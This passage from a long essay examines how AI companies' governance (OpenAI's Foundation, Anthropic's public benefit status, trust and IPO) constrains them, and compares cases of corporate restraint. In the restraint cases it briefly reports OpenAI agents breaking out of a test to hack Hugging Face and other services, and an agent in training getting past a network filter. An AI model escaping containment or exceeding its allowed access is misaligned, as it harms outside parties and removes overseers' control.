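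Only the nonprofit was in a good position to enforce the cap, since it would receive the excess. In 2025 it agreed to give up the cap in exchange for ordinary shares. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* puts the stake of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, at 26 percent, worth about $130 billion at the time. This was not obviously a bad trade for charity, because if OpenAI were only moderately successful, investors would never reach the cap and there would be no excess to collect. But if AGI made OpenAI enormously valuable, the nonprofit would have collected most of the excess under the old terms. It now gets about a quarter, plus some extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

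### Who has tried to enforce OpenAI's mission

OpenAI's nonprofit board answered to no investor and had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid" (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). It reinstated him after the staff threatened to leave. The board still had the legal right to dismiss him, but doing so would have left the directors in charge of a company with almost no employees.

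State attorneys general have had more success. They supervise charities, and OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit based in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say in its plans. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its for-profit arm, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general.

The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation later that year, but the Foundation still appoints all its directors and can veto major transactions. According to Fried and Reiter, a committee of the Foundation can block "PBC actions relating to safety and security", and on those matters the company's directors must ignore investors. This arrangement is stronger than anything in the Charter because it binds particular people to a particular rule. Its weakness is that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on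 the company's board, so those who would have to block a dangerous launch are mostly the people who oversee the business proposing it.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued as a donor in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable purpose. A verdict in May 2026 went against him. The attorneys general had not joined the suit, so they keep their authority over the Foundation. Private enforcement is generally difficult because few people have the money and legal standing to bring such a suit. Musk also owned a competing AI company, so he would have gained from a ruling that crippled OpenAI whether or not it made anyone safer.

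### What Delaware can make a public benefit corporation do

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...".

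The duty to balance leaves directors a great deal of freedom. Under Delaware law, a decision meets this duty if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. Directors who delayed a model for a year would pass this test, and so would directors who released it after a short review, provided they had considered the danger. Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict of interest, so a director with a stake worth billions can still weigh humanity's interests against those of shareholders.

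Someone who lost her job to an AI system, or whose hospital an AI-assisted attacker shut down, cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose, though she might have an ordinary claim for damages. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance that purpose against other interests, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

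Going public therefore made Anthropic's mission easier to enforce. Two percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $30 billion, a stake hardly anyone but its largest backers could hold alone. At the offering price of $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a modest charity or one former employee could own. A plaintiff would still have to persuade a court that no sensible director could have made the decision, and courts have rarely had to apply that standard to a public benefit corporation.

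The law also requires a statement to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has advanced its purpose, but the board chooses the objectives and the standards. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Even so, a legal purpose is stronger than a slogan. Google included "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but its directors never had to weigh that slogan against other considerations.

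Public benefit corporation status mainly helps directors who already want to be careful. Directors of such a company have no legal duty to maximize its share price. If Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, withheld a profitable model and its share price fell, shareholders could not win a lawsuit merely by showing that the directors had given up money. But a director who does not care about outsiders can comply with the law with little effort.

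### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic therefore relies more on choosing good directors than on suing directors who fail in their duties. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a financially disinterested body, elects most of the board. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal, and must give a committee of Anthropic's board advance notice of appointments. One of the five trustee posts was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

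The table shows how Anthropic has divided power since it went public.

| | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elect and remove most directors | Manage the company, set its strategy or dismiss the chief executive directly |
| Seven founders, through one special share | Cast 50.1 percent of the general vote and so elect the remaining directors | Remove the trust's directors by that vote |
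| Public shareholders | Cast votes within the other 49.9 percent; sue over the mission if they own enough | Outvote the founders |
| Employees, through their own class of share | Vote on a few specified matters | Use that class in ordinary votes |
| Suppliers such as Amazon and Google | Share in the profits and enforce their contracts | Vote on general matters with their non-voting shares |
| People whom the models might harm | Nothing | Vote, or sue over the mission |

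The founders' group has a fixed membership of seven. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the company still considers it fair to call Mann a cofounder, though he has no part in the controlling share. Each of the seven has one vote on how to use that share. If they reach no majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

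Accounts differ about the board seat that gives the trust its majority. NPR reports that the trust appoints four of the seven directors and that the founders effectively control the other three. Zinner, whose article cites the final prospectus but shares its byline with a bot, adds that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. According to the summary at the front of Anthropic's first filing, the trust "generally" elects a majority. If someone outside the trust can withhold the additional approval, the trust can fill only three seats by itself, the same number as the founders.

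The trust's power depends on its directors being willing to oppose the people who run the company. The directors can dismiss Amodei if they vote together, and the trust can replace a director who refuses. But to stop a particular launch, the trustees would have to find out about it, persuade or replace their directors, and get the board to act, all before the release. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

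The trust is also less independent than it looks. Because it controls the board, Nasdaq does not require Anthropic to have an independent nominating committee. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that the company used this exemption to give a committee seat to Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. She will hear about new trustees in advance, but this does not let her veto them.

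The founders can also dissolve the trust, but NPR reports that this would take the approval of all seven and of a majority of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee", and Mowshowitz describes the same alliance. That suggests the founders' special share would not be enough to win the shareholder vote, since otherwise they would not need the employees.

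Requiring unanimity makes the trust harder to dissolve, because a single founder who sides with the trustees can save it. If each of the seven independently had an 80 percent chance of agreeing to dissolve it, they would all agree only 21 percent of the time (0.8^7). But two are siblings, and all seven have built the company together since 2021, so they would not decide independently, and the chance is probably much closer to 80 percent than the calculation implies. Nothing public so far shows what happens when the founders and the trust disagree. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told NPR that the two were aligned when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, and that the company felt at the time that it was "leading the pack".

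Even if the trust disappeared, the public purpose would remain in the charter. Reuters reports that once most founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A hostile shareholder would then need at least two annual elections to replace a majority of the directors.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter share the usual worry that people like the trustees may be too weak. They also fear the opposite, that people who answer to nobody will harm both investors and their own mission. They call such people "self-appointed mission guardians" and cite the case of an ice cream company.

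When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about twenty years they settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because they thought selling there conflicted with the mission.

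Several American states sold their Unilever securities, customers boycotted the brand, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost more in market value than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. The directors' attempt to end the sales led Unilever to override them in 2022 and give the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

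Fried and Reiter read OpenAI's crisis the same way, since its board nearly wiped out the investors and the company later lost its most safety-minded researchers. They think the crisis explains why Anthropic gave its shareholders a "kill switch" over the trust. As of May 2026, when they wrote, a supermajority of shareholders could use it, and the full terms were not public. They expect the switch to restrain the trustees even if nobody uses it, and concede that this makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

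Two cases are very few, and Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Both cases could also be explained by the guardians having too little practical power. Unilever could undo what Ben & Jerry's directors announced, and OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not keep the staff. Guardians with a legal right but no practical power to back it can start a fight they will lose, which is worse for the mission than never starting it. If that is the explanation, the remedy is to give guardians more control over what matters to the mission, such as the authority to withhold a particular model, and fewer reasons to gamble on dismissing a chief executive.

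Fried and Reiter do not say that society would be better off without guardians, and they admit that they do not know whether OpenAI's are desirable. They also acknowledge that if guardians hurt investors while advancing the mission, the arrangement is working as intended. They find few companies that could serve as models. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia all have owners with a mission but no outside investors. A frontier AI company cannot do the same, because it needs tens of billions of dollars from people who want a return.

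Fan and Nguyen doubt that many firms will install guardians voluntarily, so they propose changing corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. A rule for everyone would also spare a company the disadvantage of being the only one with guardians, though committee members might still hold shares and owe their seats to investors. Anthropic already has such a committee, with two members. A legal requirement would make the most difference at companies whose founders would not have set up a committee themselves.

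### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026, raising $81.3 billion, and raised another $26 billion privately. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares that employees and others have a right to receive.

The price of Anthropic's shares in its IPO is mild evidence that investors do not expect the company to choose safety over profit often. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes a warning in the prospectus that the company might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, even at a near-term cost to shareholders. Yet the shares sold above the advertised range of $70 to $78, although Anthropic's promises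 would worry investors who expected it to give up profit often. Other explanations are that investors admire the mission, or that they expected enough growth to outweigh any discount for caution.

Since the listing, employees can also see each day how caution affects their wealth. According to NPR, each founder holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and the 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If a delay cut the share price by a tenth, employees would lose about $23 billion on paper. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, but they must wait up to 180 days to sell most of the rest.

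### Whether a donor's stake still rewards speed

Anthropic's founders have a reply to the worry about money: all seven have pledged 80 percent of their equity to philanthropy, worth about $112 billion at the offering price. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders have not decided the timing, size or recipients of their gifts. The only penalty for changing their minds would be public embarrassment, though that would be considerable for people this well known.

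Suppose the founders keep their pledges, and a hasty launch would raise the share price by half. A founder with $20 billion would gain $10 billion, keep $2 billion of it and give $8 billion to charity. If he doesn't care about the charities, the pledge cuts his reward for rushing by four-fifths. If he values a dollar given as much as a dollar kept, the launch is still worth $10 billion to him. If he thinks a dollar does twice as much good in a malaria program as in his own pocket, the launch is worth $18 billion to him, so the pledge makes rushing more attractive.

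In the decision rule, the pledge moves money from the developer's private gain (G) to the benefit he expects to bring outsiders (B). It works best against greed, especially since someone with $4 billion left has little use for another $2 billion. It does not restrain a sincere altruist who underestimates the danger, because he now expects every rise in the share price to save more lives.

The founders could remove most of the incentive, and keep control of the company, by giving their shares early to independent charities that would sell them and hold something else. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a founder keeps his vote in the controlling group as long as he holds 2 percent of the shares he had at the listing. A founder who gave away the other 98 percent would still help run Anthropic but would hold only about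 $400 million of its shares. A delay that halved the share price would then cost him $200 million instead of $10 billion. The founders' own lockup, which can last up to a year, prevents them from selling immediately.

Anthropic's gifts do more to reward speed. The company put 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion when Canelakes wrote. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises 50 percent, reportedly measured from the offering price. The first 50 percent rise would bring the price to $124.50 a share, when an extra 2 percent would be worth about $42 billion. Directors who care about the fund's beneficiaries have a special reason to want the price to get there.

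The value of employees' gifts also rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. About half the staff take part in a program in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, giving three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees. By one estimate, the fund, the pledges and the matches were worth $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion four days later at $87.64. Anyone at Anthropic who delayed a product could calculate how much money the delay might cost charities.

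OpenAI has a more serious version of the same problem, because the Foundation that can block its launches also owns a quarter of it. At the 2025 valuation, if blocking a launch halved the value of OpenAI's shares, the Foundation would lose about $65 billion it could have spent on charity. Anthropic's trustees are better placed to say no because they have no such stake.

The public also can't do much to make Anthropic spend its fund well. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it does not have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns as a foundation would. "Decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary," Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told The New Indian Express. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and to keep its shares out of lobbying. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*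 reports that AI companies have not settled how such funds would work or who will choose the beneficiaries.

Giving could still make up for some of the harm that spares developers. Anthropic says its fund might pay people directly, and workers who lose their jobs to AI are the obvious candidates. If 10 million people lost their jobs, the $74 billion would give each of them a one-time payment of $7,400. That would help a family for a few months, but it would do nothing for people killed by a weapon that an AI system helped to design.

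## What AI companies did when restraint was costly

Refusing to do harm is a better test of a company's concern for others than compensating people whose jobs it has eliminated, because refusing usually means turning down a sale or letting a rival get ahead. AI companies have faced that choice several times since 2025.

People outside a company can see that it held back but not why. In the decision rule, fear for the company's own people (sL) and concern for others (aH) both count against a launch, so either could have stopped it. Looking at harms that would have spared the company can separate the two. If a company withholds a model that could help someone start a pandemic, its staff may just be afraid of dying in one, but that fear can't explain why a company refuses to make fake nude pictures of strangers.

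Fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or losing staff could still explain the second refusal. A company that holds back before anyone has sued or written about the harm is under less pressure than one that waits, so the date of the refusal helps show how likely that explanation is.

### Harms that developers might share

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules on the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. For example, Anthropic had to have stricter protections in place before it trained or released a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons. The original text required the company to "temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks,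 according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

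The new rules make this replacement reasoning explicit. If Anthropic is about to have a model powerful enough to fit two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained or no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In terms of the decision rule, Anthropic promises to stop when r, the chance that a rival would cause the catastrophe anyway, is low. But Anthropic judges the size of its own lead. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei as saying that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a significant lead.

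Anthropic abandoned its old promise before it became expensive to keep. Anthropic (2026) says it put the stricter protections against biological weapons in place in May 2025 at reasonable cost. The next levels would have been much more expensive. Karnofsky (2026), who led the change, gives the fullest defense of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those levels within two years. Protecting the models from state-backed thieves by then would have meant pausing development or coming close to it, potentially for years.

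Karnofsky doubts that a pause by one company would persuade the others, because the evidence of danger is likely to stay ambiguous for a long time. Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks pausing on such evidence would look like raising a false alarm.

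The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to find out how dangerous its models were. Williams and Freund point out that declaring a model dangerous would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. People in the experiments faced a similar temptation when they declined free information about whom their choice would hurt, but Anthropic's temptation came from its own rules.

These arguments are serious, but someone who believed in amoral drift would also have predicted this sequence. When a rule was about to hold the company back, it weakened the rule and pointed to its rivals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted by Futurism. Anthropic also did not show that the safeguards it gave up were unnecessary, since it still recommends them for the industry as a whole. A change of personnel is a poor explanation.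 Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but Kaplan is a co-founder.

The promise had also been weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency". The second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause. They first reacted negatively to the change, but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy.

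An engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond anyone's control could kill Anthropic's staff too, so the episode is weak evidence about how much they care about strangers. But it suggests that fear for themselves and concern for others, even together, may not be enough to make a company keep a voluntary promise to pause when competitors are close.

Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected partners after tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On June 9, according to NPR, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. It kept Mythos restricted. So Anthropic gave up roughly two months of general sales and whatever extra some customers would have paid for the version without those safeguards.

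Most victims of an attack using Mythos would have been strangers to Anthropic, so concern for them is a plausible motive for withholding the model. But Anthropic depends on the same kinds of software as everyone else, and it would have faced lawsuits and bad publicity if criminals had used its model to shut down a hospital. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. And because Anthropic thought it was ahead at the time, it probably lost little by waiting.

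OpenAI slowed down after its agents broke out of a controlled test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as unnamed. On August 7 it delayed Astra, a new model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, saying it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the most dangerous level for hacking ability in its own rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

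On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, that Astra was at the Critical level. AFP reported that selected customers began to get it two days later, so the publicly visible delay lasted less than a month.

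OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. At the end of the month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

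OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August measures to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities, and there is no reason to doubt that. But OpenAI also had strong reasons to protect itself. Its agents had just broken into other companies' computers, and members of Congress were calling for an AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Lieu). A model that ignores its limits is also a danger to the company training it, and customers don't want one. The pauses are better evidence that self-protection can slow a company down without a new law than that OpenAI was concerned for outsiders.

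Anthropic's delay of a training run in November 2026 suggests that restraint may not always be costly. On November 30, 11 days after its shares began trading, the company said it had moved the early training of its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. That rise was worth roughly $90 billion, based on the company value of around $1.3 trillion given in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

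One morning's share price is weak evidence of what caution costs. Rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, and some investors may have bought shares for that reason. Amodei describes the delays to Anthropic's launches as "costly". The company was also under pressure from a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, which had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

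Anthropic was also less strict with itself than it wants the law to be with all companies. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic will voluntarily try waiting 14 days. A company that cares moderately about outsiders but distrusts its rivals would do much the same.

### The Pentagon's demand

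Two days after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, to allow "any lawful use" of its models. Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and its contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic could not agree to the demand "in good conscience".

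The refusal was limited. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so his position protects people abroad from surveillance less than it protects Americans. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's AI is too unreliable to run them. He thinks they may eventually be critical to national defense, and Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. Anthropic later repeated that it did not want to be involved in the military's operational decisions.

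Even so, the harm would have fallen mostly on other people. A mass surveillance program could have monitored Anthropic's staff, but the company's leaders would not have been on a battlefield where a weapon picked the wrong target.

Amodei also knew that refusing would hurt Anthropic. A senior official had told Axios that the government would make the company "pay a price", according to Scientific American. In his statement, Amodei said the department had threatened to stop using Anthropic's models, to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards, and to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never given an American company.

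The government carried out much of this. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared the company a supply chain risk. The dispute threatened a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. That is a little over 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The supply chain label was a much greater threat because it required military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic warned it could lose billions.

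Anthropic has since won one case and lost another. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on four of five claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that the Pentagon's assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the technology works. But Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second use by two votes to one. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but said that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore still forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for it. Anthropic was still contesting that ruling in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills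 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Most other explanations for the refusal are weak. The government was pushing Anthropic to give in, so fear of regulators would have been a reason to agree, and lawsuits from victims were unlikely. Recruitment and reputation are more plausible motives, since some employees might have left if the company had given in. Amodei could hardly have expected the dispute to bring in new customers when an official was promising to punish him, though it did, and CNBC reported that Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States within days.

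He adds in the same statement that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is weaker evidence of concern for outsiders, because it also kept Anthropic's models away from potential competitors.

### The companies that said yes

Other companies agreed to supply the Pentagon. xAI had already agreed to let the military use its models on classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced a classified contract within a day of Hegseth's decision. Altman said the contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics replied the wording left the government too much room, and OpenAI added stricter language about surveillance a few days later. Altman conceded the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In April The Information reported that Google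 had signed a classified agreement too.

Anthropic's refusal therefore may not have denied the military much. This resembles the third vaccine market, where refusing to trade changed nothing. But Anthropic's refusal probably affected the terms. Without a public dispute over surveillance, OpenAI would have had less reason to publish its limits or tighten them.

Google once made a promise much like Anthropic's. In 2018, after employees objected to its work on military drone footage, it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some required certifications, so it might not have won.

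Google removed the pledge on February 4, 2025. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. They promised to respect international law and human rights. Like Anthropic with its promise to pause, Google kept the pledge while it required little sacrifice and gave competition as a reason for ending it. But the people an AI weapon kills are unlikely to work at Google, so fear for its own employees gave the company almost no reason to keep the pledge.

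Concern for others could also explain both the pledge's removal and the contracts. An executive who believes that a well-armed democracy prevents wars may think that selling AI to the Pentagon protects other people. This explanation fits Google's decision less well if the company expected large defense contracts, and people outside Google don't know how much it expected to earn.

### Chatbots, deepfakes and jobs

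Chatbots can harm people who are already in distress, including children. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company announced new protections for minors within a day. A year later, after more lawsuits and the start of a federal inquiry, it said it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations. It had said that minors made up less than 10 percent of its users, so the ban cost it some business, but not most of it.

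The parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It announced parental controls about a week after the lawsuit and introduced them at the end of September. In October it estimated that about 0.15 percent of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this figure, which no one outside the company could have calculated, but it did so after the lawsuit was filed.

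Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Meta would have lost very little by removing it sooner, so it is hard to explain the delay by competition. More likely, nobody with the power to change the rule had thought hard enough about the children.

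Sexual deepfakes are an even clearer test, because the victims are often not customers. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. On January 9 xAI limited image requests on X to paying subscribers, and on January 14 it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and British and Californian authorities were investigating.

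Preventing this would have required little sacrifice. Rival companies already tried to block such requests, so xAI would not have fallen behind by doing the same. Instead, it first responded by making people pay for the feature. A company with some foresight and even a little concern for the women in the photographs would have stopped this earlier.

Companies sometimes restrain themselves and later change their minds. In August 2025 an interviewer asked Altman for a decision that had been good for the world but bad for winning. He said that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot" avatar in ChatGPT. Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, though OpenAI then postponed it. Erotica for adults need not harm anyone, so this was not necessarily a lapse, but Altman had reversed his own example of restraint.

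AI companies have shown the least restraint over jobs. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Less than a week earlier, his company, Anthropic, had released a model that was especially good at programming. No leading AI company appears to have withheld a product because of the jobs it would replace.

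Amodei could reply that he warned people when most executives kept quiet. In the same interview he suggested a tax on AI companies, perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model, and acknowledged that it was against his economic interest. He could add that no single company's restraint would save many jobs, and that workers also benefit from cheaper goods and better medicine. These points are reasonable, but the warning can also help sell Claude, because an employer who hears that it can do an analyst's work may want to buy it.

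Restraint would cost far more here than in the other cases. Anthropic might lose most of its business if it refused to sell AI that replaces workers, whereas giving up the Pentagon contract meant losing about 1 percent of a half-year's revenue, apart from the effects of the label. The remedies executives do propose would either bind every company, like the tax, or use the profits, like Anthropic's charitable fund.

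### Whether they acted before or after the outcry

Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all acted on harm to users or strangers after a lawsuit, a journalist's question or an official investigation. Anthropic refused the Pentagon before anyone had used its models for the purposes it feared, and it restricted Mythos before hackers could get hold of it. These cases suggest that much of companies' restraint comes from concern about reputation and liability, which takes effect too late to protect the first victims.

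The comparison is unfair to the companies in one respect. If a company stops nine problems out of ten before launch, the public may hear only about the tenth. Other companies' rules against using AI to undress strangers in photos got little attention until people used Grok, which lacked such rules, to do it.

Prompt action after an outcry can do a lot of good. OpenAI's parental controls, for example, may protect many teenagers. But a company may not get a second chance after a catastrophe. A drone war or an attack on a power grid could kill thousands before the first lawsuit, so companies that learn mainly from lawsuits would learn too late.

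### The cases compared

The first five cases in the table involve harms that developers might share, and the last six involve harms that would fall mostly on other people.

| Case | Who would bear the harm | What restraint would cost | What the company did | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Everyone | Possibly years of delay | Dropped it | The rule was hard to apply; rivals would go ahead |
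| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Anyone who relies on computers | About two months of general sales | Restricted it | Liability, publicity, a lead over rivals |
| OpenAI's training and Astra, August 2026 | Anyone online, including OpenAI | Weeks of delay | Paused and delayed | The Hugging Face accident, pressure from Congress |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Anyone online, including OpenAI | The planned October release | Shelved it | An unreliable product |
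| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Everyone | At least six weeks | Delayed it | Critics; the share price rose |
| Pentagon's demand to Anthropic, February 2026 | Civilians, soldiers, people under surveillance | Up to $200 million, possibly billions | Refused | Recruitment, publicity |
| Google's weapons pledge, February 2025 | People in war zones or under surveillance | Defense contracts | Dropped it | Belief that democracies need AI weapons |
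| Classified contracts, 2026 | The same | The contracts | OpenAI, xAI and reportedly Google signed | The same belief; others would sign |
| Chatbots and minors, 2024 to 2025 | Young users | Some users and engagement | Acted after lawsuits or press questions | Liability |
| Grok's deepfakes, January 2026 | Women and children in photographs | Very little | Acted after a public outcry | Regulators, blocked access |
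| Job losses, since 2025 | Workers | Much of the business | Kept selling | Benefits to others; rivals would sell |

Companies held back in four of the first five cases. In the other six, only Anthropic's refusal came before the harm. If the five cases of restraint were spread at random among the 11, at least four would fall in the first group about 7 percent of the time. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, but they aren't, because Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of them. Splitting or combining a few cases would also change the result.

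Even if the difference is real, concern for others could also explain it. The harms in the first group are mostly larger, and they would hurt strangers as well as developers. So a developer who cared only about strangers might also be more careful about a model that can break into any computer than about a chatbot that flirts with teenagers. Comparing harms of similar size would separate the two explanations, but there are too few cases.

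Restraint may also have benefited Anthropic financially. Claude gained users after the Pentagon dispute, and Anthropic's shares rose after it delayed a model. But the company's motives are better judged by what it expected when it made each decision. In February, Anthropic could foresee a large loss from refusing the Pentagon, so its refusal is the best evidence that concern for others can outweigh money when the harm would spare the developers. It had less to fear from delaying the model in November.

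## What employees have been able to change

Anthropic's chief executive refused the Pentagon, but at other companies the objections have mostly come from staff. An AI company needs engineers to build what it sells, so if enough of them refuse, they can protect outsiders even from executives who care only about profit. Since 2018, employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried petitions, sit-ins, a union and resignations, with very uneven results.

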